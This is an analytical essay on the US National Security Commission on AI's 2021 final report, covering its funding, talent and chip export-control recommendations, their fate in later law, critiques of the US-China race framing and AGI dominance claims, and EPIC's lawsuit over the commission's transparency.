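# The National Security Commission on AI's 2021 Final Report: Its Case for Competing with China and Its Critics

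## What the commission was and what it recommended

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that advised the United States government from 2019 to 2021. Congress set it up to study what artificial intelligence (AI) meant for national security, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. On 1 March 2021 its 15 members approved and submitted a final report of about 750 pages. They warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or to compete as AI spread, and that China might take the lead within ten years. They argued that the government should respond with large public spending, new institutions and tighter limits on the sale of chipmaking machines to China. Some of these recommendations have since become law or policy, often in a form the commissioners had not proposed, but several of the ideas they pressed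 hardest were not adopted.

### Creation, mandate and timetable

Congress created the commission through Section 1051 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets military policy. President Donald Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018. According to the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, the main lawmaker behind Section 1051 was Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on emerging military threats.

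The law required the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI and related technologies for the country's security and defence needs. Congress took for granted that the country should advance the technology and asked the commission how to do it.

Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the secretaries of defence and commerce also had a part in the selection. The statute placed the commission "in the executive branch", which raised a small constitutional problem. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) objected that a body with so many legislative appointees could not belong there, but he welcomed the commission and said his administration would treat it as an independent entity.

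The commission could only advise. It had no power to fund programmes or give orders to agencies. To make its advice easy to adopt, it supplied drafts of bills and executive orders with the report, aiming, in its words, for "as much specificity as possible".

An early briefing document from NSCAI (2020) gave due dates of May 2019 for the interim report and October 2020 for the final one, but the commission began work only in March 2019. By June 2019, an outline of the next year's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500* (2019), already listed a section to extend the commission's life. The interim report reached Congress in November 2019 and the final report in March 2021. Between the two reports, the commissioners sent Congress batches of recommendations, which complicates any account of their influence. The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021.

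### The two parts of the report

The final report has 16 chapters, nearly all with a "blueprint for action" that assigns tasks to specific offices. The first eight chapters form Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era". Its premise is that hostile states, criminals and terrorists will use AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and drone swarms, and that human operators cannot keep up with such attacks unaided. The commissioners therefore wanted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. To get there, the military would need to build shared computing infrastructure, develop a workforce that understands digital tools, speed up purchasing, and retire weapons ill suited to the new kind of war. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* sets no threshold for readiness and leaves the Pentagon to write its own performance goals, so there is no simple way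 to judge whether the 2025 deadline was met. Part I also covers autonomous weapons, testing and civil liberties.

Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", is about the contest with China. It opens with a proposal for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, under the vice president, to write a national technology strategy and see that agencies carried it out. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, compared it to the National Security Council, which the United States built after the Second World War. (Robert Work, the vice chair, was a former deputy secretary of defence.)

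The best-known figure in the report is $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by fiscal year 2026. The commission took as its baseline the roughly $1 billion that the government spent in fiscal year 2020, and five doublings of $1 billion give $32 billion. It also wanted a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, as a sister to the National Science Foundation. The older foundation supports research in general; the new one would carry ideas from the laboratory towards the market and accept more failures on the way. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* gives both paths year by year:

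| Billions of dollars, by fiscal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-defence AI research | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| National Technology Foundation | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The rows overlap, because the new foundation was one of several agencies through which the AI research money would flow.

The table lists a single figure of $8 billion for the Pentagon's own AI research, with no year-by-year breakdown. Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) gives the figure as $8 billion a year by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion.

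Schmidt and Work called $40 billion a "modest down payment" to expand federal AI research, but did not break the figure down. It equals the $32 billion for civilian research in 2026 plus the $8 billion for the Pentagon, which is probably where it comes from. If so, it covers only the final year of the planned increase. It cannot be the cost of the whole programme, since civilian research alone adds up to $62 billion over five years, and they expected "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years".

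The commission considered a shortage of skilled staff the greatest single obstacle to government use of AI. It wanted a Digital Service Academy to train technologists as seriously as the country trains military officers. Students would receive a subsidized degree and owe the government some years of work. The funding table allots $40 million to start the academy, $16 million for a civilian reserve of part-time experts, and a one-time $8.2 billion for a new National Defense Education Act, which would pay for schooling and fellowships.

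Immigration was the other source of talent. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commissioners proposed doubling the number of employment-based green cards (permits for permanent residence), creating new visas for entrepreneurs, and giving a green card to everyone who earned a doctorate in AI at an accredited American university. They meant this to include Chinese students. NSCAI's chapter *Technology Protection* cites evidence that 85 to 90 percent of the top Chinese doctoral talent who study at American universities stay in the United States after graduating. It also recommends special visa reviews of researchers with ties to foreign military institutions.

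### The chip recommendations, from premise to policy

The commission's reasoning is most complete in its recommendations on semiconductors. AI runs on advanced chips, and the United States no longer made the most advanced ones. Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant, "separated by just 110 miles of water" from China, produced the vast majority of them. The plant was in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. They wrote that a recent chip shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion and that a deliberate blockage would cost far more.

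The commissioners therefore concluded that the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology and have several sources of cutting-edge production on its own soil. A generation is an advance in the manufacturing process that fits more transistors onto a chip. The commission proposed to keep this lead both by speeding up American progress and by slowing China's.

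At home, the commission wanted subsidies for chipmaking. Schmidt and Work put the federal investment and incentives at "perhaps $35 billion". The chip items in the funding table total $34 billion. Of that, $15 billion would fund grants for factories, enough for about five projects at an average of $3 billion each. The other $19 billion would go to research, a national technology centre, and advanced packaging, which joins finished chips into larger units. On top of this, the commission asked for a refundable tax credit of 40 percent on investment in chip plants, which means that a company whose credit exceeded its tax bill would receive the difference in cash.

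The commission wanted export controls on the machines that make chips. NSCAI's *Technology Protection Blueprint for Action* (2021) argued that controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because the algorithms were already widespread. It also argued that sweeping controls on general-use chips would cost American firms sales and might leave the country worse off in microelectronics. China was the world's largest importer of chipmaking machines, with 29 percent of global imports between 2014 and 2018, and none of the largest or most sophisticated makers of these machines were Chinese.

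The most important of these are lithography machines, which use light to print a circuit's pattern on silicon. The commission named two types, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) and argon fluoride (ArF) immersion. EUV machines print the finest patterns. ArF immersion machines are older and shine a laser through a thin layer of water, but they can also produce chips at what the industry calls the 16-nanometre node and below. The key suppliers were in the Netherlands and Japan, so an American ban alone would achieve little. The commission proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for sales to China, under which officials would refuse a licence unless the exporter could show good reason to grant one. The policy would also cover specialized EUV components. One expected benefit was that Chinese factories would struggle to repair their existing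 equipment.

Only the part about immersion machines was new. The Dutch government, under American diplomatic pressure, had already let the export licence for EUV machines, which are made by the Dutch company ASML, lapse in 2019. Van Gerven pointed this out in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* the week after the commission's report appeared.

The report recommended much looser controls on AI chips themselves. American firms could keep selling high-end chips to China if they certified that the buyer would not use them for designated human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance, and reported their sales to the Commerce Department every quarter. The commissioners conceded that such rules would not stop a determined adversary from getting the technology. The rules were meant to keep American companies from knowingly helping with repression.

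### What became of the recommendations

By the time the final report appeared, Congress had already acted on much of the commission's advice. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which had taken effect two months earlier, contained most of the recommendations the commission had sent in March 2020. It also contained the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a White House office to coordinate AI research, gave a basis in law to a network of university AI institutes, and created a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for researchers. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation Blueprint for Action* (2021) treats these measures as "first moves" to build on. The following year's defence act adopted several smaller Pentagon items from the final report. The commission's own influence is easiest to see in these acts because it had given Congress draft text.

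Most of the research money the commission recommended did not come. Federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The commission's path called for $16 billion that year. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work, had complained of the same shortfall a year earlier, describing federal research funding in general as stagnant (SCSP, 2024). The shortfall did not leave American AI as a whole short of money, because private investment passed $109 billion in 2024. It is more relevant to Schmidt and Work's narrower fear that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs.

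Congress also did not create most of the proposed institutions, including the Technology Competitiveness Council and the Digital Service Academy. Instead of an independent National Technology Foundation, it added a technology directorate to the existing National Science Foundation in 2022. The green card proposals failed too. The chip subsidies probably fared better because they had industry support and addressed a shortage that voters could see, while the council required reorganizing the White House and the green cards would have reopened the fight over immigration. Cost does not explain the difference, because the council would have needed $2 million a year and the academy $40 million to open, far less than Congress spent on chips.

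The timing suggests that the final report deserves little of the credit for chip subsidies, because the campaign for them was already well under way. U.S. Congress' *CHIPS for America Act*, a 2020 bill, proposed a tax credit for chip investment. The fiscal year 2021 defence act then authorized the subsidy programmes without funding them, and a $37 billion plan to pay for them was circulating before the final report came out. Congress funded the programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The commission may have helped earlier, since NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had a heading on American leadership in AI hardware.

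The resulting law also divided the money differently. It provided $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The commission had wanted $15 billion for factories and $19 billion for research and related programmes, though part of its research money would have gone through the Pentagon and other agencies that the $11 billion does not cover. The law set the tax credit at 25 percent, according to ITIF's *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024), and Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Another 12 companies had only preliminary agreements. Two months later President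 Trump said he intended to renegotiate the awards. As of June 2026 there was no public sign that any of the 12 had received a final award.

Export controls went further than the commission had asked. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* describes this as reversing nearly 30 years of trade policy. The commission had proposed only certificates and sales reports for AI chips, so the core of the October rules cannot have come from its report. The machine controls are closer to its advice, but the commission had wanted agreement with the Dutch and the Japanese, and Washington acted first and negotiated afterwards. This was a considerable risk. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably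 have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The three governments reached a deal in early 2023.

The rules have changed repeatedly since. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded in 2022 by selling China slightly slower models that officials judged to be nearly as good for training AI, and in October 2023 the government widened the controls to cover those chips. It updated the controls again in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "AI Diffusion Rule", which sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips, with China in the lowest. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump reversed Biden's approach and said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

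The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, tightens controls on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. Data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Many sales to American-owned operations are exempt. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), presented the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments.

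The lithography recommendation is about half fulfilled. The ban on EUV machines has held, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits it with holding the output of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to a fraction of what the American-led industry produces. The unfulfilled half, restricting immersion machines, was the part that was new in 2021. The Dutch government has required licences for newer immersion models since 2023, but Chinese chipmakers have kept acquiring older ones and adapting them. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* similarly found that toolmakers kept supplying China with large quantities of highly capable equipment that the rules did not class as advanced, and that 69 percent of their 2024 revenue from China came from state-owned companies.

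## The argument that the United States must win against China, and its critics

The commission's chip controls, research money and White House council all rested on a claim about China. In their opening letter to the NSCAI report, Schmidt and Work wrote that the country "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They did not set out their reasons as a formal argument, but the letter and the executive summary contain one:

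1. AI gives economic and military power to the countries that apply it first.
2. China is already a peer of the United States in many areas of AI and leads in some applications.
3. If current trends continue, China could become the world's AI leader within ten years.
4. The Chinese government uses AI for surveillance and repression, at home and increasingly abroad, so its leadership would threaten liberty.
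5. Therefore the United States must win the competition.

The conclusion that the United States "must win" does not quite follow from the premises, which show only that a Chinese lead would be bad for the United States and for anyone who values individual liberty. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the effort to win would not do more harm than it prevented, for instance by provoking China or weakening safeguards at home. The letter does not state this assumption, and many of the critics have challenged it.

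### The evidence behind the premises

The commissioners based their case for AI as a source of power mostly on the nature of the technology. They argued that a machine that can perceive, decide and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an edge in any field, civilian or military. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* quotes passages in which they expected data, computing power and algorithms to matter more in war than the size of an army. They also held that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". This last claim is the weakest. A country without AI would plausibly be at a disadvantage, but it is much less obvious that adopting it a year late would do any lasting harm, and the executive summary offers no evidence on the matter.

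Schmidt and Work pointed to China's "plans, resources, and progress" when discussing its standing, but gave no figures. The plans are public, though. In 2017 China's State Council announced the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

The report's forecast about China is weaker than its reputation. The executive summary says China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in the next decade "if current trends do not change". This is a conditional claim about China's capability, with no probability attached. The headline of Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) kept a condition but turned the claim about capability into a prediction.

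The argument depends on the premise about liberty more than its place in the letter suggests. Without it, the rest of the argument would apply equally to racing against a democracy such as Japan. Schmidt and Work called China's domestic use of AI a "chilling precedent", but they also wrote that AI had already helped to fuel extremism in the United States.

The commissioners also qualified the conclusion. They wanted the United States to race "together with partners" when the goal was something like a new vaccine. They said that they did not seek a fragmented digital world, and that the country could compete without ending joint AI research or cutting off all technology trade. South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* led with this passage. NSCAI's executive summary denies that the contest resembles the space race to the moon, which leaves it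 unclear what winning would consist of. The commissioners gave a measure for chips, a lead of two generations, but the summary gives none for AI as a whole.

### The supporters' case

Supporters of the report tended to defend its recommendations more than its rhetoric. Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, understood its message to be that the United States was still ahead but the gap was "shrinking rapidly". In Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence*, they valued the report mainly as a first step towards a broader national technology strategy run by a White House office.

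Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, called the report "comprehensive, clear-eyed, and authoritative" in MacroPolo's *American Leadership on AI Requires a Partisan Cease Fire* (2021). He also noted that although the words "China" and "Chinese" appear nearly 700 times in its 752 pages, its main remedies are domestic: reorganize the government, spend more on research and chip factories, and train or admit more skilled people. Sheehan concluded that America's chief obstacle in AI was its own partisan politics. If he was right, a reader could reject the race framing and still accept much of the programme, since better schools and more research would be worthwhile even without competition from China.

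Sheehan expected the White House council to be the easiest item to achieve, and spending and immigration to be the hardest. He was right about immigration, but Congress funded the chip factories and nobody created the council. The commissioners presented everything they proposed as a way to compete with China, yet most of the research money, green cards and new institutions they wanted failed to get through. That counts against the common view, expressed by Samm Sacks of New America, another think tank, to the AI policy publication Transformer, that attaching the word "China" to a proposal is enough to get it through Washington. The framing seems to have helped most where a measure acted directly on China, as export controls do, or already had industry support.

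### Whether the framing feeds an arms race

The Nation published one of the harshest early critiques, comparing the commissioners' warnings to the Cold War claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in bombers and missiles. It predicted that if Congress adopted the whole programme, leading universities would become outposts of the Pentagon, Chinese scholars would lose their places, and medical research and work on climate change would lose funding. The result, it said, would be a new arms race "with little end in sight". In Salon's *Big Tech is fueling an AI "arms race"*, Jim Naureckas, the editor of the media watchdog FAIR, said that fear drives the whole military industry and that an arms race follows a different logic from arms control.

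The comparison to the Cold War missile gap has some merit, because that gap turned out not to exist. Salon added that American military spending was about 2.7 times China's. However, total military budgets are a poor measure of AI capability, and the commissioners mainly claimed that an American lead was narrowing, which later measurements supported.

Washington also did not start China's effort. In October 2018, months before the commission began work, Xi Jinping told senior officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). This rebuts the charge that Americans invented the rivalry, but not the more careful charge that their language makes it worse, since each government can cite the other's statements as a reason to hurry.

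There is some evidence for that. Abiri notes that the American government has rejected strict international caps on advanced models, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore them, while Beijing opposes any framework that might contain its own progress. The only firm commitment in the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain was to meet again. Sacks recalled a 2025 meeting in Shanghai at which a Chinese participant complained that the Trump administration's new AI plan made it harder to argue for safety rules in China, because its first line announced a race for "global dominance". This is a single remark about a later document, but the mechanism it describes is plausible.

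The rivalry has not ruled out talks. In October 2026, Elizabeth Economy and Martin Chorzempa discussed a new US–China dialogue on AI in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race*. The commissioners had recommended talks with Beijing on the military risks. The Nation's larger prediction about American society was never fairly tested, because Congress funded so little of the civilian programme.

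### The use of the race against regulation

Other critics focus on who benefits from the idea of a race with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that industry was using the race to resist antitrust and privacy law and to obtain public money. Its earliest example predates the commission and comes from Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which said that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper describing House antitrust bills as a threat to national security. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that the big companies funded or were linked to. In the institute's view, the commission and its successor, SCSP, institutionalized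 what had been an occasional talking point.

This is convincing as a description of lobbying but less so as a criticism of the report, because the commissioners did not argue for leaving large companies alone. Lobbyists who cite the report against antitrust law have to ignore its warning, noted by VentureBeat, that consolidation in the AI industry harmed American competitiveness by stifling competition and worsening the brain drain.

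The AI Now Institute also supplied good evidence against the lobbyists. It cited an order President Biden signed in July 2021, which declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. It also noted that China was taking antitrust action against its own champions, Alibaba and Tencent, and had a growing body of data protection law. These Chinese measures undercut the claim that Chinese firms operate without restraint.

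Abiri accepts the race for the sake of argument and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. He says that three things would have to be true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
- Regulation slows companies enough to matter.
- Arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

His best evidence concerns the first of these. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one, the top American model's lead over the top Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment.

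When two models both approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to close, whatever the real difference in ability. Votes on chatbot answers are also only a rough guide to national power. Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that a lead gained by dropping safety rules would not last, but they equally support the commissioners' warning that China was catching up.

Abiri's main targets are politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style regulation. The commissioners, by contrast, wanted a more active government, with more testing and oversight of the government's own AI systems. Still, anyone who believes the country must win has a reason to object to whatever seems to slow it down. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked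 it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The argument does not always succeed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that its backers called necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law.

### China's aims and the race to AGI

The most prominent recent criticism is that Americans have misunderstood what China wants. Much of it attacks the claim that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and that the first to build it will dominate the world. The commissioners did not make this claim in their letter or executive summary.

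Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. According to the doctrine, AI systems will take over most AI research, and progress will then become so fast that even a small lead keeps growing. The leading country will use its AI to develop weapons and defences that could disable every rival cheaply, and from then on nobody will be able to challenge it. The doctrine also depends on the winner being able to keep its own AI under control.

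Neither the letter nor the executive summary mentions AGI. The commissioners expected early movers to gain advantages across many industries and military tasks, which is a much weaker claim than saying that whoever makes one breakthrough will gain permanent supremacy.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces how the stronger claim spread. In its account, the 2021 report helped make competition with China a premise of policy, and some of the people who worked on it, such as the commissioner Jason Matheny, later joined the Biden White House. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, officials also came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever had it first would keep a decisive advantage.

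The article then compares this belief with Chinese policy. China's main plan for the technology, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require.

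Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The funding does not obviously bias the article towards its conclusion, since the article names the foundation as a funder of RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two institutes that appear to have influenced Biden's policy on China. A greater limitation is that the article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had already made this case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), so the article and that 2025 work are not independent findings.

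Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could come true if enough people believed it. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is seeking permanent superiority, they have a reason to start the race that Americans say is already under way. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI might at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes the claim that China is already racing for such an advantage.

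In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes more fully what China is doing instead. He notes that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and writes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and AGI. But Chinese policymakers and companies care more about making models efficient, getting businesses to adopt them, and building AI into physical products. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, adds that, as foreign policy, China promotes cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that other countries come to depend on its technology.

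China's actions are imperfect evidence of its aims, though. Chan himself says that limited access to chips and capital partly explains the Chinese approach. A government that could not buy enough advanced chips for an AGI project might well choose cheap models and factory robots, and might choose differently if the chips became available. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they are pursuing AGI. Abiri points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are closed, so outsiders must infer its intentions from public statements and changes in its rules.

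The critics are probably right that no good public evidence shows a Chinese state race to AGI. That does little to weaken the commission's broader argument and in one respect supports it, because the commissioners said that power would go to the countries that put AI to use, and Chan describes a China organized around doing that. One can accept the broader argument without believing that China is racing to AGI. Sheehan praised the commission's report in 2021 and is one of the main people Transformer cites against the AGI story. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, likewise accepts that the competition is real but calls the AGI version of it incomplete.

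It is less certain that China's approach is working. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that surveys of AI adoption in the two countries give conflicting results, depending on who is surveyed and what is counted. Chorzempa also doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many assume.

### The ten-year forecast in 2026

A little more than half of the commission's decade, which ends in March 2031, has passed. China has not taken the lead in the most capable models. In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as in dogged pursuit, sometimes closer and sometimes further back. In July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, topped an American coding leaderboard,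 and some commentators said the American lead was gone.

The answer also depends on what "leader" means. Chorzempa distinguishes a race for the most capable models from races to spread AI at home and abroad. The United States leads in capability. It is unclear which country leads in adoption at home, for the reasons CSIS gives. China's free models give it a real chance of leading in adoption abroad, and it already makes the best open-weight models. In Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, the speakers put the United States ahead in software and China ahead in physical AI such as robots. China is close enough on most of these measures that the commissioners' concern looks reasonable, but none of them shows that it has become the overall leader.

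The forecast will be hard to judge even in 2031, because the commissioners said what could happen if trends did not change, and then tried to change them. If China never takes the lead, their defenders can credit the chip subsidies and export controls, while sceptics can say China was never going to take it. If China does take the lead, defenders can say Congress ignored the advice, and sceptics can say the controls pushed Chinese firms to innovate. To decide between these accounts, one would need to know what would have happened without the American measures.

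Federal research spending stayed far below the increases the commission recommended, but the United States kept its lead in the most capable models, mostly through private investment. This is fairly good evidence that the recommended $32 billion a year was not necessary for holding that lead through 2026, though it might have had other benefits. The effect of export controls is harder to judge. DeepSeek trained a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best in early 2025 on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, which shows that the controls did not stop China from catching up, though they may have slowed it down.

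### How Schmidt's position moved

When the report came out, Schmidt told Axios that the United States risked dire consequences unless it invested in key technologies and fully integrated AI into its military. By March 2025 he was describing the danger in much stronger terms but was more cautious about racing. That month he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They wrote that a country with sole possession of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might be as overwhelming as "the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Amadori and colleagues cite this line as an example of the dominance doctrine.

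The three men accepted the doctrine's view of the stakes but rejected the policy that seems to follow from it, a crash programme to build superintelligence first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They argued that rivals would not wait for the United States to gain permanent control over them. China would be more likely to sabotage the project, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They thought this mutual threat could deter both sides. They still wanted the United States to compete, and recommended more chipmaking at home. Wang's involvement is surprising, since two months earlier he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

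By August 2025 Schmidt had changed his position again. In a New York Times essay, he and Selina Xu, a technology policy researcher who works with him, wrote that nobody knew how soon AGI would arrive and that Silicon Valley had become too fixated on it. They argued that China was focused much more on using existing AI than on surpassing human intelligence, and that the United States could fall behind by neglecting ordinary applications. Schmidt still believed that the United States was competing with China and might lose, but his view of how it might lose was now close to Chan's analysis and in some ways a return to the commission's own emphasis on adoption.

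## The commission's industry ties and the dispute over disclosure

Schmidt invested heavily in AI while he chaired the commission, and four other commissioners worked for companies that sold computing services to the government. Critics objected that industry had too large a role in writing the advice and that the public could not see the members' finances or, at first, their meetings.

### The members and their employers

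The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that campaigns for privacy and open government, lists the positions the members held in December 2019:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft Research Labs; Andrew Moore, head of Google Cloud AI |
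| Investment and consulting | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; Chris Darby, chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment fund backed by the CIA; Gilman Louie, partner at the venture capital firm Alsop Louie; Katharina McFarland, consultant and former Pentagon head of purchasing |
| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien, Jet Propulsion Laboratory; Ken Ford, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition; José-Marie Griffiths, Dakota State University; William Mark, SRI International; Jason Matheny, Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University |
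| Other former officials | Robert Work, former deputy secretary of defence; Mignon Clyburn, former member of the Federal Communications Commission and fellow of the Open Society Foundations |

Research institutions had one more seat than the large technology companies, but the categories overlap. For instance, Louie also sat on technical advisory boards at Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin, according to Inside Defense. The large companies were also well represented in the commission's work on research funding. An internal update from mid-2019, which EPIC (2021) obtained, names three members of the working group on AI research: Moore, Schmidt and Horvitz.

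When the commission began work in March 2019, three of the four companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, were competing for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon planned to choose a single supplier. Google, which had earlier held a Pentagon subcontract for image-recognition software, had dropped out in October 2018. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled it in July 2021. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose all four companies to share a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion.

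### The lawsuit over records and meetings

In its first year, the commission held five full meetings and dozens of working group meetings, all closed to the public, and received more than 100 briefings. EPIC tried to change this using two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request existing records from a government agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request.

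EPIC wrote to the Pentagon in February 2019 and to the commission itself on 11 September, asking for all of the commission's records and for notice of and access to its meetings. Sixteen days after the second request, it sued, filing its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019). On 16 October Trevor McFadden, a federal judge in Washington, refused to order immediate processing of the requests because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

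The government then argued that FOIA did not apply because the commission was not an "agency". McFadden (2019), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, rejected this argument on 3 December because FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch" and Congress had described the commission in those terms. Trump had objected to this placement in the executive branch when he signed the law. McFadden also pointed out that the same law created a commission on cyberspace and expressly exempted it from FOIA.

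The government next argued that a body subject to FOIA could not also be subject to FACA. In a second opinion, on 1 June 2020, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) found no conflict between the two laws, because FOIA covers existing records while FACA governs future meetings and papers. The government also invoked an exemption for committees made up only of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden rejected this argument because the commissioners were temporary, worked intermittently and all had other jobs. He dismissed EPIC's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, but ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

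After the ruling, the commission held public meetings, and its members unanimously approved the final report at one of them. But the ruling came too late for some of the commission's most influential work, its March 2020 recommendations, most of which became law. The public could follow the defence bill that contained them through Congress, but not the earlier discussions in which technology executives and their colleagues agreed on the proposals.

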